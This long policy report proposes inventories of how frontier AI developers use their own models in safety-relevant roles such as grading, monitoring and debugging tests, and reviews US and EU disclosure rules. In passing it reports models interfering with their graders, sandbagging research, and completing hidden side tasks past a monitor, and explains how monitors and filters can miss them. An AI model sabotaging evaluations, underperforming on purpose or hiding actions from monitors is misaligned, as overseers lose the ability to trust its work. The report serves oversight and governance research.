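The pilot does not test the federal inventory directly. The two highest-scoring US sources were *Military Review*, an Army journal, and news from the defence research agency DARPA. Both come from the Department of Defense, which does not have to file an inventory. The other two US sources, White House science office releases and AI-related Federal Register documents, had no signal. Even a strong signal from a civilian agency would not prove an omission, because agencies do not have to list routine drafting with off-the-shelf tools separately.

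Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that writers can evade detectors by paraphrasing, and that the signal may be better evidence about routine document production than about senior policymakers. Pangram's maker helped fund the work. Atkinson and O'Bryan propose the method mainly as a cheap way to decide where to investigate further, which seems right. Outsiders can use it without an agency's cooperation, but it needs published prose, so it could not detect a model that grades safety tests unless the model also wrote some of that prose.

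### Signs of improvement and proposed repairs

The inventory has improved in some respects. In 2024, agencies left blank about one in five required answers on how they had developed or acquired the AI, compared with fewer than 3% in 2025. The share of blank answers about demographic variables fell from 57.6% to 34.5%. But completed answers can still be uninformative. Only 36 entries in 2025 named the variables used, down from 65 in 2024, and many of the other completed answers contained a general assurance that the agency was following the law.

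Agencies also kept working on their entries after OMB compiled the 2025 file. Das and colleagues cite FedScoop's report that Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most uses after the April 2026 deadline, so many of the blanks in their study may have been unfinished work. The department moved its remaining uses to categories that did not require those answers, which would also reduce the number of blanks without giving the public more information.

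Another strength of the inventory is that outsiders could find many of these errors. Researchers could notice the missing border system, the repeated Justice Department sentence and the vanished patient-data answers because agencies had published their lists and OMB had kept the older files available.

However, the public record mostly revealed blanks, contradictions and unexplained changes. Auditors needed access to staff and internal documents to discover that Homeland Security's engineers and inventory officials disagreed about whether a listed tool was AI.

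Das and colleagues make four recommendations, the first of which is to give each use a permanent public identifier, log changes to the questions and keep old answers visible. Agencies should also link entries when they rename, merge or split a use. This would matter even more at a frontier developer, which may replace the model behind a use several times a year.

They also want agencies to explain every move into or out of the high-impact category. Each explanation would name the responsible office and the evidence it considered, and state whether the system, the criteria or only the record had changed. Their third recommendation is that the public file distinguish between overdue answers, pending updates, lapsed requirements, legally protected information and questions that never applied. It should also mark text that an agency has repeated across several entries.

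These three changes would be fairly easy to make, because agencies should already know the answers. They would make revisions visible, but they wouldn't make the answers accurate.

The last recommendation, which is more demanding, would require agencies to describe the conditions under which people oversee the AI: when review happens, what evidence reviewers receive, whether they can reject an output, how much training and time they have, and how affected people can contest the outcome. In the earlier biology test, a developer could truthfully write that a biologist checks the grader. Under this recommendation, it would also have to disclose that the biologist sees only 50 of every 1,000 answers, whether she can overturn the score, and how long she has before the launch.

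## Which internal model uses are safety-relevant

A developer has to decide which model uses are safety-relevant before it can list them. Researchers have mostly defined internal deployment instead, which only partly overlaps with safety-relevant use.

### Definitions by availability and by task

Stix and colleagues count a system as internally deployed when only its developer can access or use it. Kwon and Casper use almost the same wording in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* but add that the system must be in operation rather than still under development.

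This definition picks out the models that outsiders know least about, which may also be the ones that most affect the pace of AI research. METR found in November 2026 that a recent acceleration in Anthropic's research came largely from AI, and the models behind it were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

The definition works badly for safety decisions because developers often test a new model with an older one that is already on sale. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* of February 2026 assesses the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 could undermine the organisations that use it. It states that Claude Opus 4.5 and earlier models conducted or scored parts of the new model's alignment audit, a set of tests for unintended aims. Customers could already use Opus 4.5, so its work on the audit would not count as internal deployment. Opus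 4.6's work on its own evaluation infrastructure would count only until its launch, even if it continued the same work afterwards.

Charnock and colleagues avoid this problem by basing their definition on the work a model does, not on who can use it. Their list of "privileged tasks" includes research, evaluation, generating training data, machine learning engineering and maintaining core infrastructure. Opus 4.5's grading counts because it is model evaluation, and Opus 4.6's debugging counts both before and after the launch.

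However, many privileged tasks do not influence a safety decision. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its researchers used Codex, its coding model, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Restarting a crashed training job and summarising odd behaviour during training would both be privileged tasks. Restarting the job would not affect the evidence about the new model's dangers, but the summary would help produce that evidence if staff put it in a release report.

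The list of tasks may also be slightly too narrow. An executive who asks a chatbot to summarize a safety report before a release meeting is not obviously doing research, engineering or evaluation, but the summary may be all she reads of the report.

A model's general ability is also a poor guide to whether its use is safety-relevant. Stix and colleagues limited their analysis to highly advanced systems because small, specialised ones are less likely to pose severe risks, but they named models that monitor other models as a possible exception. The exception matters here because even a cheap, old model that could not run a research programme could easily give a dangerous answer a passing grade.

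### Four roles a model can play

A definition based on influence has to start from the decision and work backwards. A model can make the decision, recommend one, produce evidence for it, or build or repair a tool that produces the evidence. This ordering is original to this report. The table applies it to the earlier example of a model grading 1,000 answers about a dangerous laboratory procedure.

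| Role | In the biology test | Closest documented case |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the decision | A model approves the release without human sign-off | A monitor blocks agents' actions at Anthropic |
| Recommends a decision | A model reads the staff's report and advises release | A Claude model reviews proposed code changes at Anthropic |
| Produces evidence | A model grades the answers | Opus 4.5 and earlier models score parts of Opus 4.6's alignment audit |
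| Works on a tool | A model rewrites the script that passes answers to the grader | Opus 4.6 debugs its own evaluation infrastructure |

Anthropic and OpenAI both say that people make their release decisions, so the closest case to a model making a safety decision is a monitor that blocks individual actions. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. An online monitor checked their actions before execution and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. If this monitor is a model, as one of Anthropic's earlier monitors was, it decides alone whether to block each action. Blocking a single action is hardly a safety-relevant decision, but letting 30,000 agents run surely is, and that decision depends on the monitor working.

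The model that reviews code looks for common errors, security flaws and mismatches between what a change is supposed to do and what it does. People also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases. Because the model advises on code rather than releases, this use is safety-relevant only when the code is part of a test or a safeguard.

A model use can be dangerous even when it is far from the decision. Suppose the rewritten script in the biology test cuts off every answer after two pages. Of the 240 answers that would help a novice if read in full, 60 have their useful steps after page two. The grader correctly marks the shortened versions of those 60 as unhelpful and reports 180 helpful answers, below the limit of 200. The biologist who re-marks 50 answers would catch a bad grader, but she sees the same shortened text, so she agrees with the grader every time and misses the script's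 error.

Anthropic used Opus 4.6 in two of these roles at once. The model debugged the evaluation infrastructure, which is work on a tool, and analysed the results, which produces evidence. A person can check an analysis against the results, but checking a repair means reading the code or rerunning the test on a version that the model did not change.

### Models as graders and monitors

The best-documented safety-relevant uses are those where a model produces evidence. For example, Anthropic argued in its sabotage report that its training tasks were too narrow to teach a model to seek power, but it had no precise, checkable definition of "narrow". According to a footnote, it therefore gave Opus 4.5 its full training codebase and asked it to score each training environment from 0 to 100 on how likely the environment was to encourage power-seeking or very broad aims. The highest score was 18,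 though the grader failed to run on a small minority of environments.

Anthropic presented the scores as an attempt to quantify its researchers' intuition, so they were only part of the case that its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous aims. But Anthropic also used that claim to explain why it was not very worried about Opus 4.6 debugging its own tests, so one model's output became part of the reason for trusting another's. Wrongly low scores were also harder to catch than wrongly high ones. A score of 90 would probably have led someone to read the environment's code, but a wrongly low score would have looked like all the others.

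Anthropic trusted the models that ran and scored the alignment audit mainly because people had spent dozens of hours reviewing their outputs. It also cited Opus 4.5's consistent behaviour in real use. In an earlier exercise, the automated audit had found the planted quirk in seven out of ten altered models without human help. That is a fair result for an automated tool, but one of the three quirks it missed was deliberate underperformance on research, which could be mistaken for a lack of ability and could distort safety research.

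By October 2026, Anthropic was describing the danger in stronger terms. According to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company said in its registration statement for a planned share offering that AI systems assigned to assess other models had shown misaligned behaviour. It also said that models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the mechanisms used to evaluate, grade or oversee them. The warning weakens the argument that a grader is trustworthy because earlier models behaved well, though it doesn't show that any particular audit was wrong.

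Monitoring can involve several models in sequence. In February 2026, Anthropic used Opus 4.5 to look for misaligned actions in its staff's use of Claude Code, the company's coding tool. For more than 90% of employees, Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of code edits and commands, and it flagged around 10,000 items a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common false alarms and powered a tool that summarised the remaining items. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

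In Anthropic's evaluation, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 subtle simulated attacks, and at least 98% in two smaller sets of simpler or borrowed examples. Anthropic did not test the filter in that evaluation. If the filter wrongly dismissed a real case, the researcher would probably never see it. Yet the report relies on this monitoring for its claim that supervisors and employees found no actions that would contribute significantly to its main risks. An entry for "monitoring of coding agents" that described only the supervisor would leave out the filter, which is the less tested model.

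### Ratings and research that may feed into a decision

Whether a use is safety-relevant can change while the model's work stays the same. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index gives a figure of 26% for work that Claude "led". Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company noted in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. Business Today reports that the company also acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work.

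The index need not affect any safety decision if it is only a public statistic. But Anthropic relied partly on its staff survey to judge whether Opus 4.6 could do a junior researcher's job. If executives used the index to help answer a similar question about a later model, the ratings would inform a safety decision, and a model that understated its own contribution could make the company seem further from a threshold than it was.

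Automated alignment research is harder to classify. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested agents that devise ways of training bad behaviour out of a model. For each of ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark withheld from the agents, in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

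The study gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to design methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the agents' best ones. Each researcher's method was a single attempt, so they might have done better with repeated attempts. Starting the agents from human ideas did not improve the agents' results.

A new training method does not fit any of the four roles, because it changes the next model without providing evidence about how dangerous that model is. Devising the method becomes safety-relevant when a developer relies on the agents' claim that it works, for instance to argue that a safeguard is adequate. Even without making a false claim, the agents can weaken the evidence by designing a method to do well on the benchmarks the developer uses for its release decision. A good score may then show only that the model has learned to do well on those benchmarks.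 The held-back benchmark in the study reduces this problem, and an inventory entry would need to distinguish scores on held-back benchmarks from other scores.

### A materiality test for borderline uses

In financial auditing, an error is material if it could influence people who rely on the accounts. A similar test can settle many borderline cases here. A use needs an entry if a wrong or biased output could change a safety-relevant decision without anyone noticing in time.

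Some unnoticed errors are too small to matter. After publishing the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic lowered the model's score on one general knowledge and reasoning test from 53.1% to 53.0%, because an improved pipeline for detecting cheating had found three cases that the old one missed. The difference is very unlikely to have affected a release decision.

"Noticing" should be read strictly, so that a use is exempt only if its errors would show up in ordinary work, as when a faulty program crashes. If someone has to look for the errors, the use needs an entry that describes the check. For example, a developer's biology grader needs an entry even if a biologist re-marks some of the answers and would notice a problem. The entry is where a reader would learn about the biologist, and she may stop re-marking as the launch approaches.

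For example, an engineer using autocomplete to write code for the biology test might accept a line with a misspelt variable name. The program fails, and she fixes it. Another suggested line might make the program skip any answer that loads slowly. The program then runs without an error but drops the longest answers, which lowers the count of helpful ones. Nobody could tell in advance which of thousands of suggestions would distort the result, so the practical solution is a single entry stating that models help write the code for this test.

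The executive's summary also passes the test. If an executive at Anthropic had asked a chatbot to summarise the capability report on Opus 4.6 and the internal critique of it, the summary could have omitted the critique's main objection and still read smoothly. Perhaps only the executive would know that she had used a chatbot, so whoever compiles the inventory would have to ask her. If she also read both documents in full, it is unclear whether the summary could have changed her mind.

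Whether a translation is safety-relevant depends on its purpose. If an outside expert writes her assessment of a model in Japanese and staff read only a machine translation, a lost "not" could reverse her conclusion, so this use needs an entry. Translating the finished system card for customers in Japan does not need one, because the decision has already been made by then.

The test is harder to apply when nobody knows how close the result will be to the limit. If the grader counts 180 helpful answers against a limit of 200, a modest grading error could change the decision, but if it counts only five, the decision would change only if it had missed nearly all the helpful answers. Staff have to set up the grader before they know the result, so they should apply the test to the results that are plausible.

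A decision can also rest on so much evidence that no single piece seems able to change it. For Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic drew on automated evaluations, trials with people, expert testing and outside assessments. A developer could dismiss each model use as immaterial, much as federal agencies argued that an AI tool was not a "principal basis" for a decision. That reasoning fails if the same model graded several of the tests, since one flaw could affect all of them. Uses that share a model or a piece of code should therefore be judged together.

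The hardest cases are those where even careful staff would miss a model's errors. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks, where people struggle to tell good work from bad. Models that do this research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other models spot, even if no model is attempting sabotage. The developer would then base its confidence on flawed results. If this is right, staff are poor judges of which errors they would notice, especially in the research where it matters most. When they are unsure, they should list the use, as federal agencies must do under OMB's instructions.

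### When models write most of the code

One objection is that this definition covers everything. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at Anthropic in May 2026, and about 90% of the company's research and development involves "collaboration" with it, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*. Almost any code might eventually affect a safety test. A list of every use would be too long to read, and staff would have little time to write it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review is already the company's bottleneck.

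Entries can describe classes of use, although the objection is right about individual actions. Charnock and colleagues already ask developers which kinds of task their models do. "A model screens the actions of internal agents before they run" is one entry, even if the model screens a billion decisions a month. Much of the 80% would need no entry, because a fault in a billing page or a customer app doesn't change the evidence about a model's dangers.

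But classes can be too broad. "Models help write research code" would be true but almost useless, like the single "yes" a federal agency gives to report that it uses AI to generate code. A developer should split a class when the uses in it contribute to different decisions, play different roles or go through different checks.

According to Anthropic's account of its code review, people reviewed changes to its shared codebases, which contained most of the nontrivial code used directly to develop models but only some of the research code. Employees were also supposed to approve many of Claude Code's actions as it worked, but most had set it to approve code changes automatically. A script for a dangerous-capability test could therefore be reviewed or unreviewed, and a single entry for all evaluation code would hide which.

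Shared code is the hardest part of the objection. Every test may depend on the same program for scheduling jobs or storing files, and models may have written much of that program. The materiality test partly addresses this, because most faults in the program would disrupt other teams' work and somebody would notice. But a deliberate fault might affect only the safety tests. When Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main one, the model succeeded 18% of the time with its reasoning monitored. The company took this as a sign that a model with real hidden aims would very probably be caught. Still, a single success in code that every test uses could compromise them all, so this code should have its own entry even if its ordinary faults are easy to see.

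## What developers must disclose and what they disclose now

Two US states and the European Union already have rules that cover some of what a developer does with its own models. The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the EU, companies can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) and follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. None of these rules requires a developer to list how it uses its own models, but developers write documents under each of them that could mention those uses.

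| Document | Who receives it | When | Does the public see it? | Does it reach individual safety-relevant uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | Everyone | Yearly review; material changes within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | No, only the general approach |
| Report on a new model (California, New York) | Everyone | By the time of release | Yes, with redactions | Only if the developer volunteers them |
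| Summary of internal-use risk (California, New York) | A state office | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No | Only if the developer's risk assessment covers them |
| Incident report (California, New York) | A state office | Within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | No, but lawmakers get an anonymised yearly report | Only a use involved in a serious incident |
| Model report under Measure 7.1 (EU) | European AI Office | When a model goes on the market, then after material changes | The Code does not specify this for internal use | Partly: it asks about use in developing, overseeing and evaluating models |

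### California's SB 53

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or begun training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

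Each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might give expert help with a biological weapon or evade its developer's control. The framework must cover ten topics, two of which mention internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms.

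A framework describes procedures, so a developer could comply without mentioning any particular grader or monitor. The report that accompanies a new model is more specific, because a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not require the developer to disclose the extent to which models took part.

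A large developer must send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from ..." every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Safety-relevant uses are most likely to appear in these summaries. A company that assessed whether its coding agents could sabotage its research would probably have to mention the model that monitors them. But the summaries could easily omit the grader in the biology test, which might be a small model below the computing threshold. Even if the grader were a frontier model, the company might not consider a grading error a risk from internal use, since the harm would come later, from the model it released.

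Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most incidents the law defines involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A coding agent that secretly disabled its monitor might qualify, but a grader that missed 60 dangerous answers by mistake would not, even though its error could lead the developer to release a dangerous model.

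SB 53's rule on false statements could matter more for an inventory. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's management of it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The rule would probably cover even a voluntary inventory. A company that claimed a biologist re-marked 50 of every 1,000 answers, when it knew she had stopped, could be breaking the law. The exception might protect a company whose employee copied the written procedure without knowing that she had stopped. The rule would be harder to apply to a missing entry, unless the company had also claimed that its list was complete.

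### New York's RAISE Act

New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original text with one that closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the amendment, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) calls the final version. The original act would have taken effect 90 days after becoming law. The amendment delayed this, which gives developers more time to work out whether the law covers them and to prepare, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

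The two states use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, and both require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. In New York, the summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the public cannot request them. New York's RAISE Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state.

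New York's law is somewhat stricter. A developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while California's law requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A company needs the New York office's agreement to report less often than quarterly. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred or having good reason to believe so. The New York office may pass summaries of internal-use risk to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law provides for passing on incident reports and reports from employees but does not mention the summaries.

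Large developers must also register with the New York office every two years, and the office will publish a list of them. The registration form covers ownership, addresses and contacts, but not the developers' models or how they use them.

The act lets the office make rules and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore arguably require an inventory of safety-relevant uses without a new law, although the act does not oblige it to.

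### Measure 7.1 of the EU Code

According to the European Commission, the Code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Signatories must give the European AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers. Under Measure 7.1, they must describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Delaney and colleagues point out that the Code's glossary defines use to include use by the signatory itself.

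This comes much closer to safety-relevant uses than anything in the state laws. Grading a test is evaluation, screening an agent's actions is oversight, and repairing the code that trains a model is development.

However, the measure covers how a developer uses the model it is reporting on, not which other models it relied on to make decisions about that model. Suppose a developer files a report on model A in January and uses A in June to grade the biology test for model B. In January, the developer could say only that it expected to use A for evaluation. When it later reports on B, Measure 7.1 covers how it has used B, so that report need not name A as the grader. To find out which models helped assess B, an official would have to search the reports on all the other models.

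The description can also be very general. Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify what developers should disclose about internal deployments. A company might therefore satisfy the measure with one sentence saying that the model helps evaluate other models.

Signatories must update a report when a model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gets new tools, or when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their safety justification. They judge for themselves whether either condition is met. Starting to use a model as a grader changes its influence but not its capabilities, so a signatory could reasonably conclude that it didn't need to update the report.

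### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal deployment

The Code clarifies duties under the AI Act, so it matters which models the Act covers. According to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), it remains an open question whether the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally.

Part of the difficulty comes from the Act's distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which is roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable. The Act covers companies that put AI systems "into service" in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. An internal coding agent could therefore count. Pistillo also considers whether the Act could apply because the company uses the system from a base in the EU, or because people in the EU use the system's output.

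For general-purpose models, however, the provision on scope mentions only "placing on the market". Apollo Research acknowledges that a company could cite this wording to argue that internal use of such a model triggers no duties. The usual reply is that under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think most working internal models would qualify, because the models can't do much until staff connect them to tools and company infrastructure.

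The European Commission's guidelines support wide coverage. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the guidelines' examples of placing a model on the market include using it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product to others. A grader that a release depends on would arguably fit that description, but a model that helps with an abandoned experiment would not.

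A company could also rely on two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read this narrowly, as covering, for example, models built for safety experiments but not models that speed up commercial development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. A developer might argue that grading tests is "testing", but Apollo Research reads the exemption as ending at any deployment, including internal deployment. On that reading, the developer could train its grader under the exemption but not use it. Both narrow readings are reasonable, but a company with a lot at stake could contest them.

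The Act covers any model a company already sells in the EU, however the dispute is resolved. This limits the dispute's effect on safety-relevant uses, because developers often test new models with older, released ones. The dispute matters most for a model that never leaves the company. Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly a high-level framework for such models, because the Code ties the detailed reports to placing a model on the market.

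### Three gaps in the rules

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper compared these rules with a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape the oversight lawmakers intended.

One problem is that the scope of the rules is unclear. California and New York both require a review before a company uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. It could refer to how long staff have used the model, how many of them use it, or how much they rely on its output. The problem is more serious in the federal bill. It prohibits deployment without compliance but defines deployment as releasing a system outside the developer's custody, which seems to exclude internal use.

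Compliance checks also assume a fairly stable product. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then fine-tunes and connects to new tools every day through February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company can treat each step as too small to report. The same could happen to the grader in the biology test. Staff might swap the model behind it and rewrite its instructions twice between quarterly summaries, and no single change would seem important enough to mention.

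The third gap is that regulators depend on the company for information. Users, researchers and journalists quickly notice problems in a public product, but they can't do this for an internal system. The federal bill would let officials request code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), but officials would first have to know which companies to ask. California and New York receive regular reports, but these are summaries without the underlying data. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

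An inventory would help most with the lack of information, because officials who knew that a model graded the biology test could ask for the grader's error rate. It would help with changing systems only if developers updated entries when they changed the grader. The scope would remain unclear unless the rules also defined which uses need an entry.

### A common reporting standard

Delaney and colleagues proposed a single form of risk report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. It covers two threats: a model that takes harmful actions on its own initiative, and an insider, such as an employee or contractor, who misuses, steals or tampers with a model.

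For each threat, the developer assesses the model's means (the skills to cause harm without detection), motive (the inclination to cause it) and opportunity (the chance to cause it despite access controls and monitoring). It then combines the evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. For example, the developer might report that a coding agent can hide a fault in a safety test, that the agent behaved well when it seemed to be unobserved, and that a monitor caught most simulated attempts.

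Delaney and colleagues expect arguments that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken as models improve. They think motive will matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developers' aims. Opportunity is easier to test, since staff can instruct a model to attack the safeguards and count how often it succeeds.

A developer would issue a new report within 14 days if a change invalidated the previous safety case, and otherwise every three months. The developer would present the strongest arguments against its own conclusions and explain why it left out any recommended evidence. Most of the material on misbehaving models could appear in a public summary, but the material on insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex because it could help someone plan a theft.

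Under the section on opportunity, developers would disclose several facts that belong in an inventory. They would briefly describe what they use models for, especially "high-stakes decisions such as training run sign-offs, compute allocation, and deployment gating". They would also disclose how much model-written code enters production without human review. For each AI monitor, they would report what share of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms. If models help run the security controls, the report would also include an assessment of those models. These disclosures are much more precise than anything in the three sets of rules.

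The standard's weakness is that it covers a system only if it poses a higher risk than any the developer has already released. The higher risk must come from greater capability, fewer safeguards, or a new kind of training that makes misalignment harder to rule out. This makes sense for a report about dangerous models, but a safety decision can depend on a harmless one. For example, a released model that only reads and marks test answers is no more dangerous when the company uses it than when customers do, so it could fall outside the standard even if a release depended on its marks.

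### What the developers disclose

By mid-2026, developers had published some statements about internal use, mostly in documents on other subjects. The table uses Anthropic's system card and sabotage report for Opus 4.6 and statements cited by Charnock and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues, and Pistillo. A dash means these sources give no example of a model doing this work, though the company may have published one elsewhere.

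| Developer | Evaluation | Monitoring | Training | Safety analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Older Claude models ran or scored parts of the Opus 4.6 alignment audit; Opus 4.6 debugged its own test infrastructure | Opus 4.5 flagged coding agents' actions and Sonnet 4.5 filtered the results | Existing Claude models help develop new ones | Opus 4.5 scored training environments for the sabotage report |
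| OpenAI | — | A public account of how it monitors internal coding agents | Codex monitored and debugged a training run | — |
| Google DeepMind | — | General safeguards for risky internal deployments | — | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | — |

Anthropic's statements are the most specific of these. For several uses, the company named the model, described its task and explained how people checked the work. It also tested its monitoring with "model organisms", models that it had trained to sabotage or deceive. But the details are spread across different documents, and some are much vaguer than others. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Pistillo quotes, states that Anthropic used versions of the model "substantially internally" before release. That statement doesn't indicate what the model was used for.

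According to Delaney and colleagues, Anthropic has also disclosed that it accidentally trained Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 against their written reasoning in at least two separate incidents. Such training can teach a model to leave unwelcome thoughts out of its written reasoning, where a monitor might look for them. Anthropic was uncertain how much the incident involving Mythos Preview had affected the final model's reasoning. An inventory entry for a monitor that reads such reasoning would need to mention the incidents, because this training could make the monitor less reliable even if nobody changed the monitor itself.

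OpenAI's clearest example is the sentence about Codex that Charnock and colleagues quote. In it, OpenAI identified the users (its research team), the model family, the task (monitoring and debugging) and the project (training new versions of Codex). OpenAI did not say which version of Codex did the work, whether the model changed code or only reported problems, or who checked its output. So a reader cannot tell whether Codex restarted crashed jobs or produced evidence that influenced a release.

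OpenAI has described its monitoring more fully. Charnock and colleagues cite a public account of how the company checks its internal coding agents for signs of misalignment and which teams handle the alerts. The GPT-5.5 system card also mentions internal use of a version that was not yet final.

The Google DeepMind documents that these papers cite are mostly about policy and capability. The company's Frontier Safety Framework describes possible safeguards for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. Its reports on Gemini 3 Pro assess how well the model could automate AI research. The company can cover both subjects without disclosing whether Gemini graded a particular safety test.

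Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* discusses internal deployment, but the definition Pistillo quotes covers only models "exclusively available to Meta personnel". It excludes released models that are also used inside the company to grade tests. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment in 2026, so public documents are not outsiders' only source of information.

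Neither Charnock and colleagues nor Delaney and colleagues point to a developer that publishes an inventory of safety-relevant uses. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on internally deployed models. They count "constructing and reconciling an inventory" of such models among the initial costs of their proposal, which suggests they do not expect every company to have one ready. Even that inventory would list only models, and one model can have dozens of uses.

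Developers have some understandable reasons for disclosing little. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details could reveal valuable working methods to competitors, help an attacker evade safeguards, or embarrass a company whose models work with little supervision. They suggest publishing general summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted outsiders. This would protect trade secrets quite well, but they admit that a regulator might still dislike what it found.

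They also prefer a separate regular report to a section in each system card, because a system card can leave out work that did not contribute to the model being released. Developers would publish the report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of models changed significantly. Developers would have to include new uses in privileged tasks, such as evaluation, even if they thought their previous safety case covered the risk.

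That rule would make the report nearly an up-to-date inventory. But for companies that cannot answer every question, Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with four: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ in ability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The question about which tasks the models do is not included, so a developer could answer all four without revealing that a model graded the biology test.

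## What an inventory of safety-relevant model uses would record

An inventory entry needs to connect a particular model to a particular decision, and no existing form does that. OMB wrote its federal inventory for agencies, so the questions cover suppliers and personal data in some detail. Charnock and colleagues wrote questions about a developer's internal models as a group. A developer could borrow from both but would have to add some of the most important questions itself.

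### The fields of an entry

The entry proposed here has nine fields. Some come from the federal form, some from the four categories in the table by Charnock and colleagues (capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance), and others from the fixes that Das and colleagues recommended for federal inventories. "New" means that none of these sources has an equivalent question.

| Field | Question | Origin |
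|---|---|---|
| Persistent identifier | Which use is this, and did earlier lists include it? | Federal form, made permanent as Das and colleagues recommended |
| Decision affected | Which safety-relevant decision could a wrong output change? | New |
| Model and version | Exactly which model did the work? | Capabilities, for the model family; the version is new |
| Role | Did the model decide, recommend, produce evidence or work on a tool? | Usage, for the kind of task; the role is new |
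| Tools and data | What could the model read, change or run? | Federal form, for data; usage and governance, for autonomy and prohibited uses; actual permissions are new |
| Human check | Who checked the output, on what evidence, and could they reject it? | Usage, for the share of work reviewed; Das and colleagues, for the rest |
| Failure modes and tests | How does the model go wrong in this role, and how often? | Federal form and safety mitigations, for testing in general; tests in the role are new |
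| Dates | When did the use start and end, and when did the last check take place? | Federal form, for the start; the rest is new |
| Reason for change | What has changed since the last version, and why? | Das and colleagues |

Readers could sort the list by the decision field to see every model use that contributed to a given release. The federal high-impact label does not identify the decision.

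The identifier, the dates and the reason for change let readers follow a use from one inventory to the next. The FBI listed its use of Amazon Rekognition, a commercial image-recognition service, in the 2023 federal inventory, but FedScoop noted that the use did not appear in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. The three fields would have shown whether the FBI had stopped using the service, renamed the entry or left it out.

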